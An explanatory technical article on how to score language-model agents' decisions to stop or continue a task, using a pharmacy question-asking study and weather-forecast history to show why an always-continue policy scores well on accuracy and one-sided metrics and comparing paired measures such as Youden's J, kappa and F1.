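# Scoring stop-or-continue decisions: paired metrics and the policy that always continues

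## What is a stop-or-continue decision, and how is it scored?

A stop-or-continue decision is a choice between doing more work on a task and ending it with the work done so far. Many tasks involve a long series of these choices. Statisticians have long studied rules for making them, and people who build language models now also score them. They collect moments at which somebody had to choose, determine the right choice at each one, and count how often a program makes it. However, a program that never stops scores very high on some of the obvious counts.

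A pharmacist makes stop-or-continue decisions many times a day. When a customer has a cold and a bad cough, the pharmacist might ask about fever and then about phlegm. After each answer, the pharmacist either asks another question or recommends a medicine. *History taking and response to an adult diarrheal case* spells out WWHAM, a common checklist for these conversations: who is the patient, what are the symptoms, how long have they lasted, what action has the patient already taken, and what other medicines does the patient take. The checklist helps with what to ask but doesn't settle when to stop, because one customer volunteers half the answers in the first sentence and another has to be asked for each.

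The cough conversation is a sample from *Grounded in Reality* (2025). Wei, Chen and colleagues trained language models to play the pharmacist, using logs of real conversations between licensed pharmacists and people looking for over-the-counter medicine. At each turn, the model must produce both a question and a verdict, CONTINUE or STOP.

Some programs must make the same choice. A search agent answers a question by running searches and reading the results, and after each batch of results it must either search again or answer. A coding agent edits a software project and runs tests on it, and after each command it must either keep working or submit its patch (the set of changes it has made).

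### Policies, cases and labels

A *run* is one attempt at the task from beginning to end, such as one conversation at the counter, one question researched, or one bug fixed. A *decision point* is a moment in a run when a *policy*, which is any rule or model, must choose whether to stop or continue given what it has seen so far.

The pharmacist follows a policy, and so does a language model that plays the pharmacist. A policy can also be a one-line rule. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that submits a coding agent's patch once the agent's own tests have passed twice in a row with no change to the patch in between. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that ends a search agent's search when the estimated usefulness of new results has stayed below a threshold for several steps in a row.

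The decision at step *k* can depend only on what the agent has seen so far. Yang and colleagues call this history *h*ₖ, and it includes the task, the agent's own replies and the outputs it has received up to its *k*-th command. In probability theory, the moment when such a rule stops is called a stopping time. A rule that could read the hidden tests that will grade the patch might stop at exactly the right command every time. Researchers compute what that rule would achieve as a ceiling for real rules, but nobody could use it on a live task.

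To score a policy, a tester cuts a run at one decision point, keeps only what came before it, and attaches the correct choice. The result is a *case*, and the attached choice is its *label*. The label is to continue in a *continue case* and to stop in a *stop case*.

Where does the label come from? Wei and colleagues take it from the part of the conversation after the cut, which the policy does not get to see. If the pharmacist went on to learn something that mattered for the recommendation, the label is CONTINUE. If nothing of the kind remained, or the conversation was over, the label is STOP. Here is what that rule gives for the cough conversation, supposing that the pharmacist recommends a medicine straight after the last answer:

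| What the policy has seen | What the pharmacist had still to learn | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold and a bad cough | Fever or not, type of cough, colour of phlegm | Continue |
| The above, and no fever | Type of cough, colour of phlegm | Continue |
| The above, and a cough with yellow phlegm | Nothing | Stop |

So one short conversation yields two continue cases and one stop case. The label for each case is based on what one pharmacist did. Another pharmacist might have asked about other medicines first or stopped one question sooner. From here on, "correct" means matching the label.

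### The two errors

Since there are two kinds of case and two possible choices, every scored decision falls into one of four boxes:

| | Policy continues | Policy stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Continue case** | Right | Error: stopped too early |
| **Stop case** | Error: went on too long | Right |

Stopping too early means acting on too little information. A dry cough and a cough with phlegm call for different medicines, so a pharmacist who recommends one before asking which cough the customer has is guessing. *Practice of pharmaceutical care by community pharmacists in response to self-medication request* links inappropriate recommendations to gathering too little information from the customer. A search agent that stops too early gives an unsupported answer, and a coding agent that stops too early submits a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

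Continuing too long wastes time and money. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) point out in *Termination Lag* that every extra step by a coding agent requires another call to a language model, over a text that gets longer each time, and may break code that already works. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up documents before it answers. Luo (2026) notes in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* that retrieving more text can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Continuing too long can therefore make the result worse as well as waste resources, so it is a mistake to treat continuing "just in case" as the safe choice.

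Telling a coding agent to submit the first patch that looks plausible would be just as much of a mistake. The agent cannot see the tests that will grade its work, so it has to do some checking before it submits, as Cim and colleagues also say. Which of the two errors is worse depends on the job, but a plain count of mistakes treats them as equal.

### From counts to rates

Three numbers describe how a policy does on a test of this kind.

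- *Continue accuracy*, **C**, is the share of continue cases on which the policy continues.
- *Stop accuracy*, **S**, is the share of stop cases on which the policy stops.
- The *continue share*, **p**, is the share of all cases in the test that are continue cases.

C and S describe the policy's choices, while the continue share p is a property of the test and is fixed before any policy makes a choice.

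Wei and colleagues call C and S "When-to-Continue" (WC) and "When-to-Stop" (WS). If continue cases are treated like sick patients in medical testing, C corresponds to sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive), S to specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative), and p to prevalence. C and S are clearer names because sensitivity and specificity swap if stopping counts as the positive result.

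Overall accuracy is the share of all cases on which the policy chooses correctly, and it follows from the three numbers. Let the test have N cases. Then pN of them are continue cases, and the policy is right on C × pN of those. The remaining (1 − p)N are stop cases, and the policy is right on S × (1 − p)N. Add the two and divide by N:

accuracy = pC + (1 − p)S

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) gives the same identity for medical tests, where accuracy is sensitivity times prevalence plus specificity times (1 − prevalence). Accuracy is therefore an average of C and S, weighted by the proportions of continue and stop cases. With equal numbers of each, it is the plain average.

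For example, suppose a tester cuts 30 pharmacy conversations into 100 cases, with one stop case from each conversation and 70 continue cases in all, so p = 0.7. The tester runs three policies on these cases. The first is an ordinary policy that reads the conversation and gets most decisions right, the second always continues, and the third always stops.

| Policy | Right on continue cases (of 70) | Right on stop cases (of 30) | C | S | Overall accuracy |
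| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 56 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Always continue | 70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Always stop | 0 | 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

For the ordinary policy, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74, which agrees with the count of 74 right out of 100. The policy made 26 errors, stopping too early 14 times and going on too long 12 times. The policy that always continues made 30 errors, all from going on too long. The two policies are close in accuracy, even though the one that always continues would never recommend a medicine.

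The accuracy figure also moves when nothing about the policy does. Rearranged, the formula is

accuracy = S + p(C − S)

so for a policy with C above S, such as the ordinary one here, accuracy goes up as the share of continue cases goes up. On a test with equal numbers of each kind the ordinary policy would get 0.70. With 90 continue cases out of 100 it would get 0.78. In both it makes the same choices at the same rates. Grunau and Linn make this complaint about medical studies, where the researcher decides how many sick and how many healthy people to enrol, often for reasons of budget or convenience, and the "prevalence" in the study is artificial as a result. The tester who decides where to cut conversations, and how many cuts to keep, has the same power over p.

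C and S come from reading the four-box table along its rows. Reading down the stop column gives the *precision* of the policy's stops, which is the fraction of them that were correct. The ordinary policy stopped 32 times, 18 of them correctly, so its precision is about 56%. Precision can look like the same kind of measure as S when a results table lists them together. Luo, for instance, reports both precision and recall for STOP decisions, and the recall is what this report calls S. Like accuracy, precision depends on p, because adding continue cases to the test gives the policy more chances to stop wrongly.

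### One-sided metrics, paired metrics and trivial policies

A *one-sided metric*, such as C alone or S alone, is computed on only one kind of case. The table above shows the problem with using either alone, since the policy that always continues has the best C of the three and the policy that always stops has the best S. Wei and colleagues give a similar warning about their own When-to-Continue figure, calling it somewhat misleading because a high value may only mean that the model trivially continues.

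*Paired metrics* are C and S reported together, or a score that depends on both. Overall accuracy is a paired metric if the test contains both kinds of case, but it is a weak one because S hardly affects it when p is close to 1. Other combined scores, such as Youden's J (C + S − 1), do not include p.

A *trivial policy* ignores the evidence in the case. The simplest are the two *constant policies*, always continue and always stop. Another is to flip a weighted coin. If the coin lands on "continue" 70% of the time, regardless of what the customer has said, then on average the policy gets 70% of the continue cases and 30% of the stop cases right. A *clock policy* stops from a fixed step onwards, like a pharmacist who asks every customer three questions and then picks a medicine. This is less obviously silly than the other policies, because the number of questions already asked carries some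 information about whether the pharmacist knows enough, but it still ignores the answers.

Trivial policies are useful baselines. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which ignores the input features when making predictions, and its documentation describes it as a simple baseline to compare against more complex classifiers. A model that reads the whole conversation should beat a policy that reads none of it. If the two score about the same on a metric, a good score on that metric isn't evidence that the model can decide when to stop.

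### The other meaning of "paired"

Statisticians already use "paired" for something else, and the two uses are easy to mix up because both appear in work on stopping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the older use. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, and then computing the standard error (the margin of uncertainty in an average) from those differences. For *n* questions the variance of the average difference is

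(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / *n*

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance is usually positive, and subtracting it gives a more precise comparison for free.

Yang and colleagues apply this to stopping rules. They record a coding agent's run to its end, then work out which patch each rule would have submitted and what the run would have cost by the time the rule stopped it. If the recording is faithful, they need no new runs, because a rule that only ends a run doesn't change what came before. This method compares two policies on one run, whereas paired metrics compare two kinds of case under one policy.

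A statistically paired comparison can still rest on a one-sided metric. Suppose the ordinary policy and the always-continue policy are both run on the 70 continue cases from the pharmacy example. Only the always-continue policy is right on 14 of them, and there are none where only the ordinary policy is right. The always-continue policy's accuracy is therefore 0.20 higher, with a standard error of about 0.05 (treating the cases as independent, though cases from the same conversation are not quite independent). This difference is statistically significant by the usual standards, even though the always-continue policy never stops when it should.

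## Why can a policy that always continues score well?

A policy that always continues can score well for two reasons. Some metrics leave out the moments when it should have stopped. Others include those moments, but a typical run has many points where continuing is right and only one where stopping is right, so the stopping point has little effect on the score.

To calculate the second effect, suppose every run in a test has *n* decision points and continuing is correct at all but the last. Then p = (n − 1)/n, which is also the accuracy of the policy that always continues. That accuracy is 75% with four decision points per run and 98% with fifty, as in a long coding run.

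Both effects appear in the results of the pharmacy study that Wei and colleagues at Alibaba published in October 2025. They call their method Learn-to-Ask.

### The data and the metrics

Wei and colleagues used logged conversations to avoid training the model on a simulated customer. A model can learn to exploit a simulated customer's quirks in ways that fail with real people.

They used 2,000 conversations, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. According to the dataset card for *RealMedConv*, which Alibaba's DataJuicer Team released in 2025, the conversations cover 20 common, mild conditions and typically last three to five turns. The team machine-translated them from Chinese. The card's sample conversation ends with a marker where the pharmacist would have looked up a medicine.

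The researchers cut each conversation at every turn. To label each cut, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the medical information that the pharmacist went on to collect. If the list is empty, the label is "stop".

The list is also used to grade questions. A second language model gives a question 1 if it is directly about an item on the list, 0.5 if it is highly relevant to one, and 0 if it is irrelevant to all of them. Order doesn't matter, so if the pharmacist asked about fever and then the cough, a model that asks about the cough first still gets full credit.

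Four of the resulting metrics matter here: C, S, overall accuracy, and a question-quality score that Wei and colleagues call "What-to-Ask" (WA). Here are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters from Alibaba's 2024 series, before and after Learn-to-Ask training:

| Model | C | S | Accuracy | WA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.975 | 0.155 | 0.751 | 0.501 |
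| Trained | 0.944 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.665 |

The "untrained" model is the one without this particular training. It was prompted to output a stop signal once it had enough information to suggest a medicine, but it did so in fewer than one in six of the cases where it should have.

C went down with training, so anyone who looked only at C would conclude that Learn-to-Ask had made the model slightly worse. The researchers warn about this figure and say that they keep it for completeness.

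### How much better than nothing was the untrained model?

A policy that always continues has an accuracy equal to the continue share p of the test. An accuracy of 0.751 sounds respectable for a model with no special training, but it has to be compared with p on the same test.

The published figures are enough to work out p. Solving the accuracy formula for it gives

p = (accuracy − S) / (C − S)

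and for the untrained model this is (0.751 − 0.155) / (0.975 − 0.155) = 0.596 / 0.820, or about 0.727. Rounding in the inputs can move the answer by only about 0.001. The larger model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, had C = 0.915, S = 0.521 and accuracy 0.807 before training, which gives 0.726. The trained 7B model's row is less useful for this purpose. Its C and S are so close together that rounding alone allows anything from 0.67 to 0.78.

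A p of 0.727 is also consistent with the length of the conversations. If each conversation contributes exactly one stop case, it contributes about 3.7 cases in total, which is within the range of three to five turns given on the dataset card.

So a policy that always continues would have C = 1.00, S = 0 and an accuracy of about 0.73. The untrained model's accuracy is a little over two percentage points higher. The table below shows the rates as errors per thousand cases, and adds a version of the model that Wei and colleagues trained without any reward for stopping. The figures for the two constant policies are calculated because the paper doesn't list them.

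| Policy (7B) | C | S | Accuracy | Stopped too early, per 1,000 | Went on too long, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always continue | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.727 | 0 | 273 |
| Trained without stopping reward | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.73 | about 0 | about 268 |
| Untrained | 0.975 | 0.155 | 0.751 | 18 | 231 |
| Trained | 0.944 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 41 | 20 |
| Always stop | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.273 | 727 | 0 |

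The untrained model made 249 errors per thousand, and 231 of them were extra questions after the pharmacist had finished. Training removed almost all of these extra questions but added about 23 premature stops per thousand. Accuracy rose from 0.751 to 0.939, but these figures don't show how little the untrained model was doing. A program that prints "continue" every time would score nearly 0.751, so a reader who doesn't know p might overrate the untrained model by taking its score to be three quarters of the way to perfect.

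### Training without a reward for stopping

The row without a stopping reward comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The 7B model ended up with C = 1.00 and S = 0.02, which is almost the same as the always-continue policy. Its questions were still good, with a WA of 0.63, close to the fully trained model's 0.67.

In this ablation, Wei and colleagues removed the reward for correct stops, dropped every stop case from the training data, and rewrote the prompt so that it no longer mentioned stopping. A model trained without stop cases and not told that it may stop will naturally continue. The ablation shows what scores such a model gets, but not that a model with a free choice would learn to always continue because doing so earns a high reward. Even under these conditions, the 32B model didn't collapse completely, with C = 0.97 and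 S = 0.33.

An experiment with different data comes closer to the case where stopping remains available. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer complicated questions by sending search queries one at a time, with the option to stop at each step. Part of the training used comparisons that ranked sending another query above stopping while some required evidence was still missing. When the researchers trained on these comparisons alone, the model sent another query at 99.6% of the points where evidence was missing, but stopped at only 10.1% of the points where it had all the evidence.

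In this experiment the model could stop but mostly continued, after training that only favoured continuing. The figures aren't strictly comparable with C and S in the pharmacy study, because Levy and colleagues compute them over the points each policy reaches on its own, while the pharmacy test gives every policy the same cases. They also say that their full training method teaches what to ask more readily than when to stop.

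### A reward that depends on the decision

Learn-to-Ask tries to prevent this by making credit for a question depend on the decision to ask it. For each case, the reward is

R = R_s × (1 + β R_a) + Ω

R_s is 1 if the model's choice to stop or continue matches the label, and 0 otherwise. R_a is the grade for the question. Ω is a format score, which is 1 for a message with one question, 0.5 for two, and 0 for more. Without it, a model could ask five questions at once to raise the chance that one earns a good grade. A wrong decision also sets Ω to 0. The constant β sets how much the question counts.

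The published averages show how the numbers work out. With β = 2, and with a correct stop counting as a perfect question, the formula reproduces the average reward of the untrained and trained models at both sizes to within 0.001. So the possible outcomes include these:

- a correct stop earns 3 + 1 = 4
- a correct continue with one perfect question also earns 4
- a correct continue with one useless question earns 1 + 1 = 2
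- a wrong decision earns 0, however good the question.

This is much better than rewarding questions alone, because continuing when the conversation should have ended earns nothing. But the always-continue policy still earns reward on the other 73% of cases. If it asked one perfect question every time, its average would be 4 × 0.727 = 2.91. The fully trained 7B model averaged 3.27 and the untrained one 2.17. The ablated model, which almost never stopped, averaged 2.35, a higher total reward than the untrained model's even though it was worse at stopping.

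Multiplying also seems to matter less than having a stopping reward at all. Wei and colleagues also tried adding the terms, and say that multiplying is consistently slightly better. In their table, multiplying gave a higher average reward than adding for the 7B model (3.27 versus 3.20) but a lower one for the 32B model (3.15 versus 3.19). S was at least 0.88 with either method.

### The policy that always stops

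Wei and colleagues use S as their main measure of stopping. They describe the 7B model's training result as a jump in termination accuracy from 0.16 to 0.93, and treat a high S as a sign that the conversation is efficient and doesn't tire the user.

On that measure, the always-stop policy would beat the trained model without asking a single question, and its conversations would certainly be short.

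A model can score well on S and still do badly on C, as one of the study's comparison models did. It was a 32B model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred reply was the pharmacist's, and the rejected one was irrelevant to the conversation. The model's S was 0.87, almost the same as the 0.88 from Learn-to-Ask, but its C was 0.52, so it stopped too early in nearly half of the cases where it should have continued. Its accuracy was 0.62, well below what it would have got by always continuing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that DPO collapsed at this size.

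### Which questions count towards question quality?

WA looks like a separate matter, since it grades questions and not decisions. However, it too depends on when the policy stops.

The main text describes WA as an average over the turns where continuing is correct. The appendix adds the condition that the policy must also have chosen to continue. The average therefore leaves out turns where the policy stopped too early, so which turns are graded depends partly on the policy's own decisions.

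Suppose a test has 100 continue cases. The model scores 0.8 on the 60 where a good question is obvious and 0.2 on the 40 where it can't find one. If it continues on all of them, its WA is (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.56. If it stops on the 40 hard cases, they drop out of the average and its WA rises to 0.80, although it asks fewer useful questions in total.

Multiplying WA by C fixes this because every premature stop then counts as a question worth zero. In the example, the two policies then score 0.56 and 0.48, which ranks them correctly. The correction makes little difference to the main comparison in the published results. The untrained 7B model drops from 0.50 to 0.49 and the trained one from 0.67 to 0.63, so training still improved the questions by a wide margin. For the 32B DPO model, the correction lowers an already poor score from 0.23 to 0.12.

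The correction does not address the opposite fault. WA leaves out stop cases, so a model can keep asking after it has everything it needs without lowering its score. That is how the ablated model could have such a good WA. Its corrected WA is 0.63, the same as the fully trained model's.

A related problem is that a model that asks many vague questions may find as much as one that asks a few precise ones, and so look equally good. Levy and colleagues deal with this by comparing two models after the same number of questions.

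### What the labels are worth

The labels behind all of these scores have several weaknesses.

The last decision point of every conversation is a stop case by definition, whether or not the pharmacist knew enough. The pharmacist asks no more questions after looking up a medicine, so the list of information still to be collected is empty. If a pharmacist forgot to ask what else the customer was taking, a model that asks about it at that point is marked wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits the pharmacists' preference for short conversations. They suggest that later versions could penalise a model for finishing without asking about allergies, for example, even if the pharmacist never asked.

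Labels can also wrongly favour continuing. If the pharmacist asked one more question than necessary and got an answer, that answer goes on the list, and the earlier cases become continue cases. A continue label therefore means only that the pharmacist learned something more, whether or not they needed to.

The list is another source of error because a language model writes it. The researchers tune that model's instructions against a small set of examples that people have checked. They also want to keep very common items off the list, because a model could otherwise collect easy rewards by asking everyone the same routine questions, such as whether they are pregnant. One method they suggest is to flag any item that appears in more than, for example, 80% of a few hundred conversations. They list allergies, past illness, pregnancy and current medication among the things professionals routinely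 ask about before choosing a medicine.

This is a sensible defence against a lazy questioner, but it can make "stop" the correct answer when the pharmacist still has a question to ask. Suppose the only question left is about allergies. Filtering it out empties the list, so by the rule in the main text the model should stop, and asking about allergies would count as an error. It isn't clear how often this happens. The appendix mentions some cases labelled "continue" even though the list is empty, so the list can't have determined every label.

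Because the labels follow the pharmacists, a model can get most of them right by imitating the pharmacists directly. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to do this by reproducing the pharmacist's next message. At 32B, imitation gave C = 0.94, S = 0.87 and accuracy 0.93, against 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 for Learn-to-Ask. So Learn-to-Ask had no advantage at that size in deciding whether to stop or continue, but it did better on the questions, with a WA of 0.64 against 0.43 for imitation. At 7B, Learn-to-Ask was clearly better at stopping too, with S = 0.93 against 0.74.

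Logs from other kinds of work have similar problems. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes training customer-support agents on replies that human operators wrote. The researchers check the operators' claims against a knowledge base and the recorded outputs of the agent's tools, and give credit for matching a claim only if those sources support it. A pharmacy version might check a conversation against a list of questions that a safe recommendation requires, and label the case by which questions were missing.

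None of this justifies the always-continue policy. Some of its 273 errors per thousand may be reasonable questions the pharmacist should have asked, but the policy would keep asking after those too.

### The live service

Wei and colleagues also tested a 32B model in real use. They trained it on a private dataset more than 100 times larger, put it into an Alibaba service called Medication AI Assistant, and for four weeks gave some users the new model and others the previous one. They report that the new model reached a 93% "information completeness rate" and an 88% "good-question rate", and that conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a parallel service with human staff.

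They call the completeness rate the online counterpart of S, which is an odd match because complete information suggests that the model didn't stop too early, while S measures whether it stopped once it had enough. A model that kept questioning people for much too long could have an excellent completeness rate, provided that they kept answering.

The purchase figure is also weak evidence about stopping. A comparison with historical data may reflect other differences, such as who used each service and when. A customer may also buy a medicine even if the model recommended it with too little information.

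The company made all of these measurements on its own product, and the data behind them aren't public. The claims have also varied. The abstract of the 2025 version says the model did even better than human experts, but the conclusion says "comparable". The later version, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, says the model "surpasses an internal expert baseline under professional audit". Its summary for lay readers calls this baseline "an existing expert system", so it isn't entirely clear whether the baseline was people or software. This version also reports improvements on several datasets instead of one.

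AgentJet's *Learning to Ask*, a tutorial on the site of Alibaba's ModelScope platform, lets other developers run a version of the training. It uses the same public conversations with a slightly different grading scheme, in which a generic question earns 0.1 and a correct stop earns full marks. The tutorial shows a graph of the average reward during training and attributes the rise to the model learning to ask one clear question about missing information. It doesn't report C and S, and it isn't an independent replication.

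That may well be what happened, but the graph doesn't show whether the model also learned to stop. In the ablation by Wei and colleagues, the average reward rose from 2.17 for the untrained model to 2.35, while S fell from 0.16 to 0.02. The tutorial's three examples don't show whether the model learned to stop either, because each is a reply to someone who has said only that a midge bit them, and at that point even the always-continue policy makes the right choice.

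## How should the two success rates be combined?

C can rise while S falls, so choosing between policies requires a way to combine the two rates. Weather forecasters faced this problem in the 1880s, and their debate produced several of the formulas used today.

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, he had judged whether conditions favoured a tornado in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table:

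| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported accuracies above 95%, and the pooled figure is 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy". Somebody who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley made 95 errors, while this person would have made 51, all of them missed tornadoes.

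Tornadoes correspond to stop cases, since they are the rare events the forecasts are meant to catch, and never forecasting one corresponds to always continuing. Finley's forecasts then had C = 2,680/2,752 = 0.974 and S = 28/51 = 0.549, on a test with p = 0.982.

### Peirce's measure

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce published an alternative in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes some fraction of the forecasts and a random one makes the rest. He measured success by the infallible forecaster's share.

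Call that share *i*, and let the random forecaster say "continue" with probability *r*. Then

C = i + (1 − i)r

S = i + (1 − i)(1 − r)

Adding the two lines cancels *r* and gives C + S = 1 + i, so i = C + S − 1, which is J. For Finley, J = 0.974 + 0.549 − 1 = 0.523. His record matches that of someone who knows the outcome for 52% of the forecasts and guesses the rest, calling a tornado on about one guess in 18.

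W. J. Youden reinvented the measure for medical tests in 1950, and Murphy lists two later reinventions in meteorology, one of which is not quite identical.

J also has a simpler reading. Written as C − (1 − S), it is how much more often the policy continues when it should than when it shouldn't. A policy that ignores the case can't show any difference. If it continues with probability *q* whatever it has seen, it does so on a share *q* of both kinds of case, so C = q and S = 1 − q. Therefore

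J = q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0

for every value of *q*. Always continue is the case q = 1, always stop is q = 0, and coins fill the range between them. The continue share p doesn't appear anywhere, so the result holds on any test with both kinds of case. It doesn't cover clock policies, because the step number can differ between continue cases and stop cases.

A coin flip's J is zero only on average. On a test with 70 continue cases and 30 stop cases, a fair coin's J has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a score of 0.1 on a test that small is little evidence of skill. The precision of J usually depends mostly on the number of cases of the rarer kind. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) reports a standard error of 0.069 for Finley's J despite his 2,803 forecasts, and nearly all of that error comes from having only 51 tornadoes.

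Randomly changing some decisions can improve accuracy, though. Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as occurred. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that if Finley had discarded 49% of his tornado forecasts at random, he would have correctly forecast 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%. His J would have fallen by half, to 0.26. In general, turning a random fraction of a policy's stops into continues reduces J by that same fraction.

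### Equitability

Gandin and Murphy turned this property into a requirement in 1992. As Hogan and colleagues report their definition, a score is equitable if it meets two conditions:

1. All random forecasters get the same expected score, including those that always give the same forecast.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the four counts in the table, divided by the number of cases, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the share of each kind of case. Adding a constant is allowed.

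The first condition matters because a score that breaks it will sometimes rank a coin above a policy with real skill. If two coins get different scores, a policy can be better than the coin that resembles it and still score lower than the other. Whoever runs that policy could then get a higher score by ignoring the evidence and tossing the higher-scoring coin.

Together the conditions leave almost no choice. Suppose that a score gives *a* points for a right continue, *b* for a premature stop, *d* for a right stop and *e* for going on too long, and averages the points over all cases. Always continue gets pa + (1 − p)e, and always stop gets pb + (1 − p)d. Set both to zero and use them to eliminate *b* and *e*. The average for any policy then simplifies to

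(pa + (1 − p)d) × (C + S − 1)

The first bracket is the score of a perfect policy. If a perfect policy gets 1, the score is J. The only remaining choices are to rescale or shift it.

Meteorologists use a measure called the "equitable threat score", which is not equitable despite its name. It is one of two measures Gilbert proposed in 1884. He subtracted the number of hits expected by chance from both the number of tornadoes correctly forecast and the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both, then divided the first result by the second. For Finley's forecasts, chance would give 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 hits, so the score is (28 − 1.82)/(123 − 1.82) = 0.216.

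The score breaks the second condition because the counts appear in its denominator. Hogan and colleagues show with a tiny example that it breaks the first as well. Take four forecasts and two events, and let the forecaster say "yes" to two of the four at random. With probability 1/6 both are right and the score is 1. With probability 4/6 one is right and the score is 0. With probability 1/6 neither is right and the score is −1/3. The average is 1/9, while a constant forecaster gets 0. (J in the same three outcomes is 1, 0 and −1, which averages to 0.)

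This flaw hardly matters in practice, since the excess falls below 0.01 after about 30 forecasts. It is much worse in some other scores. For an event that happens 2% of the time, sets of 1,000 random forecasts average about −0.5 on two scores that users value for rare events.

Hogan and colleagues would keep the first condition and drop the second, which they suspect Gandin and Murphy added mainly to make the mathematics tractable. Without the second condition, other measures qualify, including the Heidke skill score. M. H. Doolittle had already derived that score in 1888, and for two categories it has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators.

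### What the trivial policies get

The table below gives the common ways of combining C and S, with what three trivial policies get on a test like the pharmacy one, with p = 0.73. Some formulas need the policy's *continue rate* k, which is the share of all cases on which it continues:

k = pC + (1 − p)(1 − S)

| Score | Formula | Always continue | Always stop | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
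| Accuracy | pC + (1 − p)S | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | (C + S)/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| J | C + S − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 2CS/(C + S) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | the smaller of C and S | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1, continue class | 2pC/(p + k) | 0.84 | 0 | 0.59 |
| F1, stop class | 2(1 − p)S/(2 − p − k) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
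| Cohen's kappa | 2p(1 − p)J/(p + k − 2pk) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | J × √[p(1 − p)/(k(1 − k))] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin's figures are for a large test. The Matthews correlation of a constant policy is strictly 0/0, which people usually count as 0.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class. Always continuing gets an F1 of 0.84 on the continue class, which looks like a good result in a table of model scores. But F1 doesn't count correct decisions on the other class, which here are the correct stops. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fatal flaw for tasks where both kinds of error matter.

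Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes, so always-continue gets only 0.42. Random guessing can do better. The best random policy continues with a probability equal to the continue share, and it gets a macro-F1 of exactly 0.50 on any test. A macro-F1 of 0.55 is therefore a poor result, though it may look better to readers who expect the scale to start at zero.

The harmonic mean and the minimum are attractive because always continuing and always stopping both score zero. But both measures can rank a fair coin above a model with some skill, which the first equitability condition rules out. The untrained 7B model in the pharmacy study had C = 0.975 and S = 0.155, so its harmonic mean is 0.27, far below the coin's 0.50, even though its J of 0.13 shows a small amount of real skill. The low harmonic mean is partly defensible, since a model that so rarely stops is not much use. But a score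 that ranks the coin higher isn't measuring how well the model distinguishes cases where it should stop from cases where it should continue.

Kappa and the Matthews correlation are zero for all three trivial policies, but they change with p even when C and S stay the same. A policy with C = S = 0.9 has J = 0.8. With equal numbers of continue and stop cases, its kappa and Matthews correlation are also 0.8. In long runs where 98% of decision points are continue cases, kappa falls to 0.24 and the correlation to 0.35.

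Collot and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the policy hasn't changed. But 84% of that policy's stops in the long runs would be premature, which a user would want to know and can't work out from J. Anyone using kappa or the Matthews correlation for this purpose should compute it at the value of p found in real use, which may differ from the value in the test.

### A reversal with published figures

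The choice of score can reverse a ranking. The 32B model that Wei and colleagues trained with DPO, the preference method that collapsed in their pharmacy study, had C = 0.52 and S = 0.87. Here it is beside the policy that always continues:

| Score | Always continue | 32B DPO model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| F1, continue class | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.29 |
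| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.35 |
| J | 0 | 0.39 |

Always continuing wins on accuracy and on continue-class F1, and loses on the other four.

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. When some of the always-continue policy's decisions are changed to stops, each right stop adds one correct decision and each premature stop removes one, so accuracy improves only if more than half of the stops are right. About 40% of the DPO model's stops were right, which is too few to improve accuracy but more than the 27% expected from stops placed at random. The model had learned something about when a conversation is finished, but it stopped far too readily.

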